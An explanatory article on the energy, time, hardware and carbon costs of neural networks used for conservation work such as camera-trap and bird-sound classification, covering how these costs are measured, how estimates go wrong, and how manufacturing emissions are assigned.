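# The energy, time and hardware costs of neural networks, and whether they matter for AI in conservation

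## What conservation uses neural networks for, and the complaint about their cost

Conservation AI means artificial intelligence used deliberately to reach conservation goals. It includes chatbots and programs that search satellite images for animals, but much of the work is simpler, such as identifying the species in a photograph or a few seconds of sound. Most of the programs that identify species are neural networks, and some researchers argue that such networks need too much data, hardware and energy for a field meant to protect nature.

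The photographs come from camera traps, which take a picture when a warm body moves in front of them. Ecologists typically mount them on trees. The sounds come from small recorders that turn on at scheduled times, a practice called passive acoustic monitoring. Both devices run for weeks with nobody present, which suits animals that are rare, nocturnal or shy. They also record far more than anyone has time to go through.

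### The backlog

At the Wolong reserve in China, cameras had produced 500,000 images of giant pandas by 2023. *From pixels to conservation* (Xuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sorting them by hand would take a year of expert labour. The Snapshot Serengeti project in Tanzania has gathered some 11 million pictures since 2010. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that volunteers classified the early ones, until pictures came in faster than they could work. Many camera-trap images show no animal. *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attributes large numbers of empty images to misfires, and notes that someone still has to look at them and throw them away.

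Sound is no quicker to label. A specialist takes as long to identify birds from recordings as in the field, according to *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*. Lomas, Gascoyne and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Hopfield Neural Networks for Bioacoustic Detection and Call Monitoring*, needed about ten hours to label 1,064 one-minute clips from a lemur enclosure, and they were listening for only two kinds of call. A recent bird survey in Gothenburg collected 10,691 hours of sound. At that rate, one person would need about 6,000 hours to label it, more than three years of full-time work, and a survey with hundreds of possible species would surely go slower.

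### One photograph

In *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, Sharma and Zhao (2026) give a small worked example. They searched the Atlas of Living Australia, the national biodiversity database, for camera-trap pictures of feral cats and feral pigs taken in Queensland's Wet Tropics on one day in December 2022. They found thirteen and ran them through SpeciesNet, a species-recognition model from Google.

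The first of the thirteen pictures shows a pig. A detector scans the whole frame, draws a box around anything that looks like an animal, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pixels suggest one. A classifier then processes the contents of the box and spreads its scores over about 2,500 labels, most of them animals, with a few such as "blank" and "vehicle". For this picture the top label was the large-antlered muntjac, a deer from Vietnam and Laos, with a score of 0.21. The program has two safeguards for such cases. A location filter can remove species that do not occur in the camera's country, and when the best score is low the program falls back on a broader group. Here the final output was "Artiodactyla", the order that contains both deer and pigs, which is vague but correct.

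The model labelled eight of the other pictures as wild boar, gave three only a broader group, and wrongly labelled one as blank. Sharma and Zhao advise a visual check of anything that scores below about 0.9, so a person would still have to look at seven of the thirteen. Thirteen pictures are too few to show much about accuracy. Birch and Morris report that, on a much larger test set, SpeciesNet found 99.4% of the images that contained animals and named a species in 83% of cases, and 94.5% of those names were right. A person accepts, corrects or discards each label, and those that are kept become species records.

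### What the network does

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in it multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. For a photograph, the first layer takes in the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer outputs a score for each label. What the network can do depends on the values of its weights, and there may be millions of them.

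A convolutional neural network, or CNN, needs fewer weights because it reuses the same few across the whole image. It slides a small filter over the image, perhaps three pixels by three, and computes one sum at every position. A filter whose nine weights respond to a vertical edge will respond to that edge anywhere in the image. Later layers combine edges into stripes, ears and outlines. SpeciesNet and most related models are CNNs. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps and found general-purpose CNNs in 130 of them.

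Transformers, which Alsini found in 34, do not use a sliding filter. They cut each image into patches and compute, for that image, how much each patch should count in interpreting every other. This lets a transformer relate distant parts of a scene directly. Xuan and colleagues note that transformers typically need more training examples than CNNs do, which is a problem for rare species because few examples of them are available.

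### One sound clip

The Gothenburg survey shows the same chain for sound. For *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings* (2025), Eldesoky, Gil and colleagues fixed recorders to trees at 30 sites across the city in spring 2024. The recorders, called AudioMoths, cost less than €100 each and run on three AA batteries. Each one recorded for a minute at a time, with pauses, through twelve hours a day around dawn and dusk. The team replaced the batteries, collected the memory cards and had 641,502 sound files at the end, about 7 terabytes.

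The analysis happened afterwards, on a computer, with BirdNET, a CNN for bird sound from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. A CNN takes images as input, so the program first cuts each minute into three-second clips and turns every clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy of a sound spreads over frequency and time. It uses a Fourier transform to work out how much energy a very short slice of the recording has at each pitch, and draws the result as one column of pixels. It then moves on a few thousandths of a second and draws the next column, so that a rising whistle appears as a rising line. BirdNET's *Models* page says the 2023 version uses two spectrograms per clip, one for low and one for high frequencies, each 96 pixels by 511. Applying a single three-by-three filter at every pixel of one spectrogram would take about 440,000 multiplications. The whole network performs roughly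 0.8 billion arithmetic operations per clip, and its file takes up 50 megabytes.

For each clip, BirdNET returns species names with scores. Eldesoky and colleagues limited it to 343 species that people had reported from Gothenburg, and it produced 4.66 million detections of 338 of them. Keeping only detections with scores of 0.85 or more left 250,472 detections of 206 species. An ornithologist listened to a sample of up to 50 files for each species, 5,007 minutes in all. For 146 of the 206 species, every detection in the sample was false. The team used these results to fit a random forest, a much simpler statistical method that combines many decision trees, and used it to select which of the remaining detections to keep. The published data set holds 239,597 records of 61 species, each with a site, a date and a time.

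The network cut the expert's listening to about 83 hours, less than one per cent of the recordings. The expert was still needed, because without those 83 hours the city's bird list would have included well over a hundred species that the evidence did not support.

### Where training happens, and where models run

A network's weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network an example with a known label, measures how far the output is from that label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many. Inference is the use of the finished network on new data. It runs only the forward calculation and doesn't change the weights, so one round takes very little computation compared with training. But inference happens far more often. *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological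 Distributions* describes a single study that ran nearly 10 million three-second windows of audio through BirdNET.

Few conservation projects train a network from scratch. Google trained SpeciesNet on more than 65 million labelled images, and anyone can now download it as a file of one or two gigabytes. This initial, general training is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of further training for a particular place or task. Smith, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *When the desert comes alive*, wanted to follow the birds of an Australian desert through wet and dry spells. They ran BirdNET on their recordings, corrected its mistakes by ear, trained it further on the corrected clips, and repeated the cycle 21 times. After an observer had checked 200 clips of each species, the adapted classifier recognised 29 local species well enough to use on 8,523 hours of sound.

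Alsini counted 112 studies that ran the finished model on a workstation or server, 19 that used a cloud service and 41 that ran it on or near the camera; the other 29 did not specify. A computer in or beside the sensor is called an edge device. A phone can be one too. The BirdNET Live app, described in the University of Würzburg's *Identify birds offline* (2026), recognises animal calls without an internet connection. The AudioMoths in Gothenburg only recorded sound and did not run a model.

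Birch and Morris report that SpeciesNet can process about 30,000 images a day on an ordinary laptop, and 250,000 or more on a cheap gaming graphics card. They also write that a researcher is analysing the 11 million Serengeti images "in just days". At those rates, the laptop would need a year and the graphics card up to six weeks, so the researcher is presumably using better hardware, or more of it. Modest equipment can run the model but can't process a large archive quickly, and part of the quarrel about cost comes from that difference.

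### The complaint

Gascoyne and Lomas (2025), in *First-of-its-kind AI model for bioacoustic detection*, state the case against deep networks (networks with many layers) most fully. These networks need large sets of labelled examples, which hardly exist for rare species or unusual calls. They also need costly processors. One graphics card used in a recent bird-sound study sells for £13,800, and much of the training is done on computing clusters that few fieldworkers can access, often at institutes in the Global North. Training uses energy and is slow, taking from 16 minutes to two and a half hours per epoch in the bioacoustic studies that report its duration. Gascoyne and Lomas add that people who download a pretrained model are still partly responsible for its footprint, because wide use gives the makers a reason to train it again. Even turning sound into spectrograms takes time, memory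 and energy. They conclude that the field needs lighter methods and offer a small Hopfield network that stores a few sample calls and matches new sounds against them. Lomas and colleagues also call CNNs "resource intensive", and add that zoos often lack the money and expertise for acoustic monitoring.

The complaint has force, but the introduction to Gascoyne and Lomas's paper supports it with prices and durations. Its example of "massive amounts of energy" is that ResNet-50, a well-known CNN, takes 14 days to train on one graphics card. To convert that time into energy, we would need to know how much power the card draws, and the card dates from 2015. The price and the training times also apply to making a network, whereas a ranger who runs BirdNET on a phone doesn't need a £13,800 card. The argument about retraining is meant to link use to training, and it may partly do so, but it is hard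 to say how much of a model's training one more user causes.

It is also not obvious which networks count as heavy. The network in the 14-day example belongs to the ResNet family, which *Computational bioacoustics with deep learning* (Stowell, 2022), a review of the field, lists among the designs that help to reduce power use.

Concern about the energy, time and hardware that neural networks need is older than the Hopfield papers, and environmental groups have raised wider worries about data centres. Near the end of his review, Stowell set out a plan for future research that included the heading "Low impact". He wrote that people who promote large-scale computing have a duty to consider its carbon footprint and its use of resources, including rare minerals and electronic waste. Whether training or inference matters more depends on how often each will run. In 2022 he advised starting from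 pretrained networks, or better still, leaving the pretrained part unchanged and feeding its output to a simple classifier. He also recommended architectures that need few calculations, and warned that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, can raise power use. He was cautious about edge devices. A small computer in the field can save storage and transmission by discarding useless sound early, but in many cases it may be more efficient to record on a fixed schedule and analyse everything later in batches.

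Some of this has since become common practice. Smith and colleagues started from a pretrained model, as most projects now do. According to BirdNET's version history, its computation per clip fell from 2.03 billion operations in version 2.1 to 0.826 billion in version 2.4, while the number of sounds it can label grew from 2,434 to 6,522. Critics who call neural networks wasteful therefore need to specify which network and version they mean.

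### Three questions in one

Calling neural networks unsustainable for conservation involves several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Establishing how much energy and time they use, and how much carbon dioxide this emits, requires measurement. It also requires deciding whether the total for a survey of desert birds should include a share of BirdNET's original training.

A lighter method can replace a neural network only if it does the same task. A program that separates two species of bat in a few seconds on a laptop is useful for that task, but it could not replace BirdNET in the Gothenburg survey, which had 343 candidate species.

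Whether the difference should affect anyone's judgement of a conservation project is partly a matter of values. If a CNN uses a hundred times the energy of an equally accurate simpler program, but still less than one drive to the field site, a manager might reasonably ignore the difference. Someone else might hold that an organisation that exists to protect nature should not waste even small amounts of energy, or that the price of hardware matters more than the carbon because it determines who can afford to do the monitoring.

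## Measuring computation, time, energy and carbon

Most of the figures in the complaint about neural networks are prices and running times, because those are the easiest to find. Energy and carbon are harder to determine, so people often estimate them from other measures, such as the number of operations a network performs or the days it took to train. These estimates can be badly wrong.

### What each quantity counts

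A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A network's FLOP count is normally the number of operations it needs for one input, such as BirdNET's 0.8 billion per clip. Anyone who knows the network's layers can work it out on paper. Counts for the same network can still differ, because most of the work is multiplying a number by a weight and adding the product to a running total, and some authors count that pair as one operation and others as two.

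Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. Each usually takes four bytes, so a network with 25 million parameters makes a file of about 100 megabytes. Memory is the working space that holds the weights and the intermediate results of the layers while the network runs. Training needs far more memory than inference because the program must keep those intermediate results until it has worked out how to correct the weights.

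Running time depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs the chip handles at once. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses energy, and energy is the total used over the whole run. One watt is one joule per second, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million joules. Carbon here means the greenhouse gases emitted in generating the electricity. It is measured in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

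del Rey, Cruz and colleagues (2027), in *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment*, which appeared online in May 2026, list some of these quantities for six well-known CNNs. The operations are for one image of 128 by 128 pixels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | File (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 2.9 | 0.20 | 11 |
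| NASNet Mobile | 4.8 | 0.37 | 18 |
| Inception V3 | 40.8 | 1.50 | 156 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 2.53 | 100 |
| Xception | 23.0 | 2.96 | 88 |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 | 10.53 | 56 |

Inception V3 has nearly three times the parameters of VGG-16 but performs a seventh of the operations. VGG-16 performs more operations because it applies many filters to large, detailed layers. Each filter's parameters count once, but its operations are repeated at every position in the layer.

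The team then trained five of the networks, thirty times each per machine, to tell empty chessboard squares from occupied ones, and recorded the energy that the graphics card and memory used. On a desktop computer, energy rose with the number of operations. On a server with a bigger card, Xception used almost the same energy as NASNet Mobile, although it needed eight times as many operations, and ResNet-50 used less than NASNet Mobile. A small network uses only part of a big card, and the idle part still draws power. Every network except VGG-16 used more energy on the server than on the desktop. A third machine, whose card had 2 gigabytes of memory, could train only the two smallest networks, although ResNet-50's file would fill only a twentieth of that memory.

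The same network can use different amounts of energy on the same type of graphics card. Liu, Liu and Hu (2025), in *Metrics and evaluations for computational and sustainable AI efficiency*, ran ResNet-50 on one type of card with different software and number formats. The least efficient combination used 2.6 times as much energy as the most efficient one, which did its arithmetic in 8-bit integers, so its operations were not, strictly speaking, floating-point operations (FLOPs).

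### From watts to kilograms

Two formulas lead from power to emissions:

energy = average power × running time

emissions = energy × PUE × carbon intensity

When the power varies during a run, software can calculate the energy used by adding up readings over short intervals. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy, including cooling and other overheads, divided by the energy its computers use. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry average of 1.58 for 2020. A laptop at a field station has no cooling plant, so its PUE is effectively 1. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends on where and when the computer runs. Liu and colleagues use the second formula, as do Saffar, Boisbunon and Bothe (2026) in *Domain Adaptation Under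 Wireless Network Constraints*. The formula leaves out emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

With these formulas it is possible to check the example that Gascoyne and Lomas give of massive energy use, the 14 days that ResNet-50 takes to train on one Nvidia M40 card. The figure comes from You, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ImageNet Training in Minutes*. It refers to 90 epochs on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Nvidia sets the M40's power limit at 250 watts, and 14 days is 336 hours, so:

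0.25 kW × 336 h = 84 kWh

84 kWh × 0.207 kg per kWh ≈ 17 kg of CO2 equivalent

The running time is plausible for a card of that age, at about 95 images a second. You et al. also put the training at about 10¹⁸ operations, multiplying 90 epochs by 1.28 million images by 7.72 billion operations per image. That total looks about three times too low, because the 7.72 billion covers only one forward pass. The table above confirms this (ResNet-50's 2.53 billion operations, scaled up from 128 pixels to 224, come to 7.7 billion). Training must also work backwards through the layers to find the corrections, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The error doesn't affect the 84 kWh, which is calculated from the running time, but it would affect any energy estimate based on the published operation count.

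The 250 watts is a maximum, and cards often draw much less than theirs. In a test by Kocher and colleagues, a newer Nvidia card, the H100, drew between 146 and 305 watts while training image networks. They give its maximum as 800 watts. But the calculation leaves out the rest of the computer. If that drew another 100 watts, and the machine were in a data centre with a PUE of 1.58, the total would rise to 186 kWh and 38 kg.

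The 0.207 kg per kWh is a British figure, which Durham University's *CO2 conversion factors 2023 24* lists for the university's own accounts. It is out of date because the UK Government's *2025 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2025) lowered the national factor by 15%, and the 2026 edition lowered it by another 26%, partly or wholly through a new method. Applying both cuts gives about 0.13 kg per kWh, which reduces the emissions from the original 84 kWh to 11 kg. In Germany, at the 0.381 kg per kWh that Kocher and colleagues use, they would be 32 kg.

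Reasonable choices therefore give estimates from about 10 to 60 or 70 kg, none of which is massive. A fairer concern is that researchers usually train a network more than once. In the experiments by Saffar and colleagues, the search for good settings used most of the energy, and the final training run added little.

### The same training on newer hardware

Today, the job's duration depends almost as much on the set-up as on the chip. *Stop Wasting My Time!* (2022) reports 26 minutes per epoch, or 39 hours for 90 epochs, on four RTX 3090 gaming cards. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports about ten days on a single H100, a far more expensive card. A fast card can sit idle much of the time while the rest of the computer loads images, and training schedules differ in length.

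At the other extreme, Firmus' *MLPerf Training V4.0* (2024) reports the time and energy for a result from MLPerf, an industry contest in which companies train standard networks as fast as they can. MLCommons, which runs the contest, verified both figures.

| Hardware | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| One M40 | 14 days | 84 kWh (card only, at its power limit) |
| Four RTX 3090s | 39 hours | 55 kWh (cards only, at their power limit) |
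| One H100 | 10 days | 84 kWh (card only, at its power limit) |
| Eight H100s | 13 min 21 s | 1.58 kWh (whole server, measured) |
| 64 H100s | 2 min 33 s | 2.19 kWh (servers and network, measured) |

The eight-card run used about a fiftieth of the energy in the M40 example. The two runs are not directly comparable, because MLPerf ends a run at a set accuracy, while the M40 example ran for 90 epochs. But even if the eight-card run took only half as many epochs, the energy for the same work has fallen by a factor of more than 25. At the British emissions factor of 0.207, the run's emissions come to about a third of a kilogram.

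In the last two rows, time and energy also move in opposite directions. With eight times as many cards, Firmus finished in a fifth of the time but used 39% more energy. The cards have to exchange their corrections after every step, and adding cards increases this traffic.

### When a faster run saves nothing

*What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (Nishikawa, 2026) measured time and energy together on hardware that a conservation project might use in the field. The work aimed to stop wind turbines from killing eagles and other birds of prey. Cameras monitor the sky, and a small computer, the Jetson Orin Nano, has to identify a distant bird soon enough to scare it off or halt the turbine. The computer has a 15-watt mode and a faster one, and a built-in sensor records its input power. Nishikawa ran four networks at 14 image sizes in both modes.

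The faster mode ran a median 1.60 times as fast and drew a median 1.66 times the power. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the two changes nearly cancel (1.66 ÷ 1.60 is 1.04). Nishikawa reports that energy per inference changed by a median factor of 1.03, with a range from 0.91 to 1.12. For two much larger transformers, the faster mode gave a similar gain in speed and used 13% more energy. The choice of mode therefore makes little difference to a project that runs on batteries or solar panels. Such a project would do better to pick a different network or image size. It should also consider the power the board draws when no birds are passing, which was about 3.6 watts in both modes, or about 86 watt-hours a day.

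Image size is also a poor guide to running time. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 times as many pixels as a 16-by-16 one, but the networks took only 1.5 to 2.7 times as long to process it on the Jetson's graphics processor.

Faster hardware sometimes also uses less energy. *Practical GPU Choices for Earth Observation* (2025) cites a measurement by Lee and colleagues, who moved ResNet-50 from ordinary Intel processors to an Nvidia V100 card. It ran 12 times as fast and used an eighth of the energy, so the card must have drawn about one and a half times the power. Energy use can be calculated from a running time only if the power is also known. The training times that Gascoyne and Lomas collected from bioacoustics papers are therefore good evidence of how long training takes, but weak evidence of how much electricity it uses.

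### Meters and sensors

The most complete measurement comes from a meter between the wall socket and the computer. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, pointed a camera at the display of a basic household meter, a type that can cost less than €10. *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (2026) describes a similar set-up with a smart plug that logs the total every half second. Such meters measure all the electricity the computer uses, including what it would have used anyway. The workstation on the smart plug drew 71 watts while idle. Someone who turns a computer on only to analyse recordings should count this idle power, but someone whose computer is on all day might reasonably subtract it.

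It is hard to isolate one card's power by subtracting the power of the rest of the server, because the latter varies with the workload. Kocher and colleagues tried this with a calibrated laboratory meter connected to a server with four H100s. The parts of the server that no internal sensor covered drew 783 watts when the machine was idle and 941 watts when the processors and memory were fully loaded. The team chose a figure of 811 watts, which they measured while the processors calculated prime numbers.

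Sensors inside the chips avoid this problem because they cover only the chip. Programs read Nvidia's sensors through a software library called NVML and Intel's through an interface called RAPL. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that NVML provides both a running total of energy and a power reading averaged over one second. A one-second average is too coarse for a network that classifies an image in two milliseconds. It is better to read the running total before and after several thousand images, then divide the difference by the number of images. But *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers have had to make their tests artificially long to get enough readings, which uses energy and can make the tests less realistic.

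*Small is Sufficient* (2025) says Nvidia's power readings are accurate to within 5%, but the way a program collects them can add a larger error. Many people use a command-line tool called nvidia-smi. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which the tool's readings covered only about a quarter of the running time on recent cards.

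Kocher and colleagues found a related fault while training 500 small image networks. An epoch lasted about 12 seconds on average and should have produced well over a hundred readings, but nvidia-smi returned ten or fewer in 39% of epochs. Its figures for single epochs had a correlation of only 0.64 with the laboratory meter, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell in proportion. The correlation was 0.99 over complete training runs, and also for single epochs when the team read NVML directly. A high correlation doesn't rule out a steady error, and nvidia-smi's totals for complete runs were consistently low, by a median of 8.3 watt-hours in runs that typically used 67.

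### Trackers and their errors

CodeCarbon and Carbontracker are free programs that automate this work. A researcher adds a few lines of code, and the tracker reads the chip sensors at intervals, adds up the energy and multiplies it by a carbon intensity. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) notes that CodeCarbon also includes tables of rated power for different processors, and that it can't measure losses in the power supply, cooling or peripheral devices.

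Fischer checked CodeCarbon against the household meter on one workstation, using 50 trained models, 30 of them image classifiers. CodeCarbon's figures were 20–30% too low. Fischer also tested the simplest method, which needs no sensor and multiplies the running time by the processor's rated power. Its estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. They were too high for small models, which leave the processor partly idle, and too low for large ones, because the rated power excludes the rest of the machine. The workstation's highest draw was 534 watts, with one of the largest models, compared with the 300 watts used in the estimate.

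Errors were much larger when Fischer turned off the graphics card and ran the image classifiers on the ordinary processor. In the worst case, CodeCarbon's estimate of the energy used for 1,000 images was off by 5,225 joules, compared with 12 joules for the same network on the card. Part of the increase is because the slower processor uses more energy in total, so the same percentage error amounts to more joules. The larger errors still matter for conservation, where many people analyse their recordings on laptops without a suitable card.

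Kocher and colleagues got a better result for CodeCarbon during training on their server, where it again read lower than the laboratory meter, by 10.3%. This was partly luck, because CodeCarbon overestimated the memory's power use, which offset most of the power that the sensors missed. CodeCarbon doesn't measure memory power. It assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes, or 750 watts for this server's 2,000 gigabytes, when the memory drew only 12 watts. On a workstation with 64 gigabytes, the same rule would add only 24 watts and offset much less of the missed power, which may help explain why Fischer found larger errors.

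Neither test included Carbontracker. Carbontracker reads the graphics card through NVML and the processor through RAPL, according to *Small is Sufficient*, so it too will miss the power supply and the fans.

Estimates from rated power were the least accurate in the study by del Rey and colleagues, which compared several methods on a set of held-out training runs. Multiplying the running time by the card's rated power gave a typical error of 185 kilojoules. Measuring a small part of each run reduced this to 5.5 kilojoules. Power had settled by the tenth epoch in at least 90% of runs, so they averaged it over five later epochs and multiplied the average by the total training time. Their "true" values came from nvidia-smi rather than a meter, so the test shows only that a short sample predicts the sensor's total well. The method needs little measurement and would work just as well with a wall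 meter.

An error of 25% rarely matters when choosing between two bird classifiers if one uses ten times as much energy as the other, but it matters a great deal if they differ by a fifth. Fischer found that the trackers' readings mostly followed the same pattern as the metered figures, so comparisons made with one tool on one machine are safer than comparisons between papers.

### An estimate that was 88 times too high

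The best-known estimate of AI's carbon emissions was off by much more than any tracker's. It comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum. One of their examples was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had used such a search to find a translation network, the Evolved Transformer. They reported that the search took 979 million training steps, but not how much energy it used.

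Strubell and her colleagues therefore had to estimate it. They started from a large standard translation network, which took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 cards. At that pace, 979 million steps would take about 274,000 hours. They multiplied this by the machine's power draw of 1.5 kilowatts and by a PUE of 1.58, which gave about 656,000 kWh. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, the result was 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including its fuel.

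In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the company's own records to show that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes. The estimate was therefore 88 times too high, mainly because of a mistake about running time. The search had tested its candidates on a much smaller version of the task, where each step is far quicker, and had scaled up only the winners. The estimate assumed the pace of a full-size network, which made it 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor, a little under five, arose because Google had used its own more efficient chips in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. Carbon intensity made almost no difference, since both calculations used about 0.43 kg per kWh.

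Strubell and her colleagues had no access to Google's records, and they set out their inputs clearly enough for others to find the error. The second factor is less a mistake than the result of asking a different question, because an ordinary university running the same search would not have had Google's chips or data centre. Misreading the search was a real mistake. The formula was right and the power figure was reasonable, but they lacked a correct description of the computation, which no meter could have given them.

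The 284-tonne figure was an estimate for a search through thousands of designs, which Google needed to run only once. Many people who repeated it made a further error by presenting it as the emissions from training one AI model. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues estimated that training the network found by the search emitted 2.4 kg.

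## Which costs to count, and how to divide them among users

Google's search for a translation network produced over a thousand times the emissions of training the network it found. Either figure could be reported as the network's emissions, and more accurate measurement would not remove the difference, because the smaller figure leaves out the search. In life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, the list of activities that a calculation includes is called its system boundary.

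### Before and after the final training run

Most developers who publish a training footprint count only the run that produced the released model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts much more than that run for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Activity | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
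| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating training data | 675 | 16% |
| Making the hardware | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the computing time, excluding the generation of training data, so counting only the final runs would understate that time about fivefold. Some of the hardware also sat idle for long periods. In one stage, the cards that updated the model spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for other cards to generate text.

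The ratio varies between projects. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from a team that included Morrison, estimated that development had about half the environmental impact of training, for models that went through fewer stages. A bird classifier is simpler still, so Olmo 3's results don't justify multiplying the figure for BirdNET's training by five. But the effect isn't confined to chatbots, since the search for settings also accounted for most of the energy used by Saffar and colleagues' much smaller networks.

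Fine-tuning and inference require further computing after a model is released. For large language models, which answer billions of requests a day, inference may account for more than 90% of all computing, according to a review by Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*. A classifier for the birds of one desert might run for only a few weeks, so training could easily account for most of its computing.

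Storing recordings also uses energy. A disk big enough for the Gothenburg survey's 7 terabytes would use 44 kWh a year if it drew 5 watts and stayed on all the time, but nothing while unplugged. Sending recordings over a mobile network would add more. The footprint of the whole survey should include all this, but someone choosing between two classifiers can ignore it, because the recordings take up the same space whichever program analyses them. The exception is a program that runs on the recorder and discards sound before storing it.

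### Making and discarding the hardware

Embodied emissions are the greenhouse gases from making, transporting and disposing of equipment. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, estimated them for the Nvidia A100, a graphics card that many companies used to train AI models. They took a card apart, dissolved the packaging of some of its chips in acid to measure the silicon inside, and ground up components to identify the metals in them. Making the card emits 127.6 kg of CO2 equivalent, most of it from the main chip and its memory. Air freight and disposal bring the total to 141 kg.

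To assign part of this to a training run, they divided it by the card's working hours:

embodied emissions per hour = total embodied emissions ÷ (lifespan in hours × share of time in use)

If the card lasts three years and runs constantly, the hardware accounts for 5.4 grams of emissions per hour. The card draws up to 400 watts, and generating that electricity in France emits about 36 grams per hour, so the hardware accounts for 13% of the climate impact. In Iowa, where electricity is dirtier, it accounts for about 3%.

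A card also needs a server. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a French supercomputer in which four H100 cards share one server. Making the server emitted 1,400 kg, while making each card emitted 164 kg. The figure for the cards comes from NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which gives 1,312 kg for a board of eight. *Green500* (2026) counts even more, including the network, storage and spare parts of a whole cluster.

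| Source | What it includes | Assumed life | Grams per card-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | One A100 card | 3 years | 5.4 |
| *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* | One H100 and a quarter of its server | 10 years | 5.9 |
| Morrison and colleagues | One H100, from rough estimates | 4 years | 13 |
| *Green500* | One H100 and its share of the cluster | 6 years | 23 |

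The figure of 5.9 grams assumes constant use for all ten years. *Green500* puts the emissions from an H100's electricity at roughly 40 to 500 grams per hour, depending on the grid. So even with the widest boundary, electricity accounts for more emissions than manufacture for a busy card in a data centre.

It is reasonable to assume constant use for a training cluster, but not for an ecologist's office. Suppose an A100 there works for 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day. Each working hour then accounts for 107 grams of embodied emissions, twenty times as much as under constant use. That is more than the 52 grams from the electricity used in that hour, at the recent British figure of about 0.13 kg per kWh. If nobody turns the machine off, there are also 19 idle hours for every working one. Falk and colleagues assume that an idle card draws 85 watts, so the idle hours add another 210 grams,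 more than the other two sources combined. An office that wants to reduce its computing footprint should probably consider turning off idle machines before it considers which network to use.

Carbon is also a narrow measure for people who protect wildlife. Falk and colleagues estimate that in training GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, using the cards caused 97% of the climate impact, but making them caused 81% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals. Much of this comes from the heat sink, which is almost pure copper, and copper mines pollute rivers. Cleaner electricity would not change this. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) modelled 174 of Nvidia's workstation cards in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* and found that the emissions from making a card have risen since 2013.

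### Small devices that are rarely busy

Manufacture accounts for a much larger share of the impact of small devices. It causes nearly 75% of the environmental impact of edge devices, according to Chen, Mandel and colleagues (2026) in *A Greener Edge*, and over 80% of the carbon footprint of mobile devices, according to *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025).

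How soon the emissions from a computer's electricity exceed those from its manufacture depends on how many hours a day it runs. Raspberry Pi's *Supporting carbon removal* gives 6.5 kg of CO2 for making, shipping and disposing of one of the company's small, cheap computers. If the computer draws 3 watts around the clock, it uses 26 kWh a year, which emits 3.4 kg on the British grid, so its electricity emissions pass 6.5 kg after about 23 months. If it runs for only an hour a day, that takes about 46 years. The 6.5 kg figure is uncertain. Raspberry Pi's *A better model for silicon* explains that the company had been estimating the emissions of its chips by weight. When it switched to a model based on how factories make them, its product footprints fell by around 30%, although the products had not changed.

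The device that uses the least energy doesn't always have the lowest total emissions. Chen and colleagues compared two solar-powered boards that listened for spoken keywords. The one with a special AI chip used less energy but had higher total emissions, because making it emits 1.14 kg, compared with 0.39 kg for the other.

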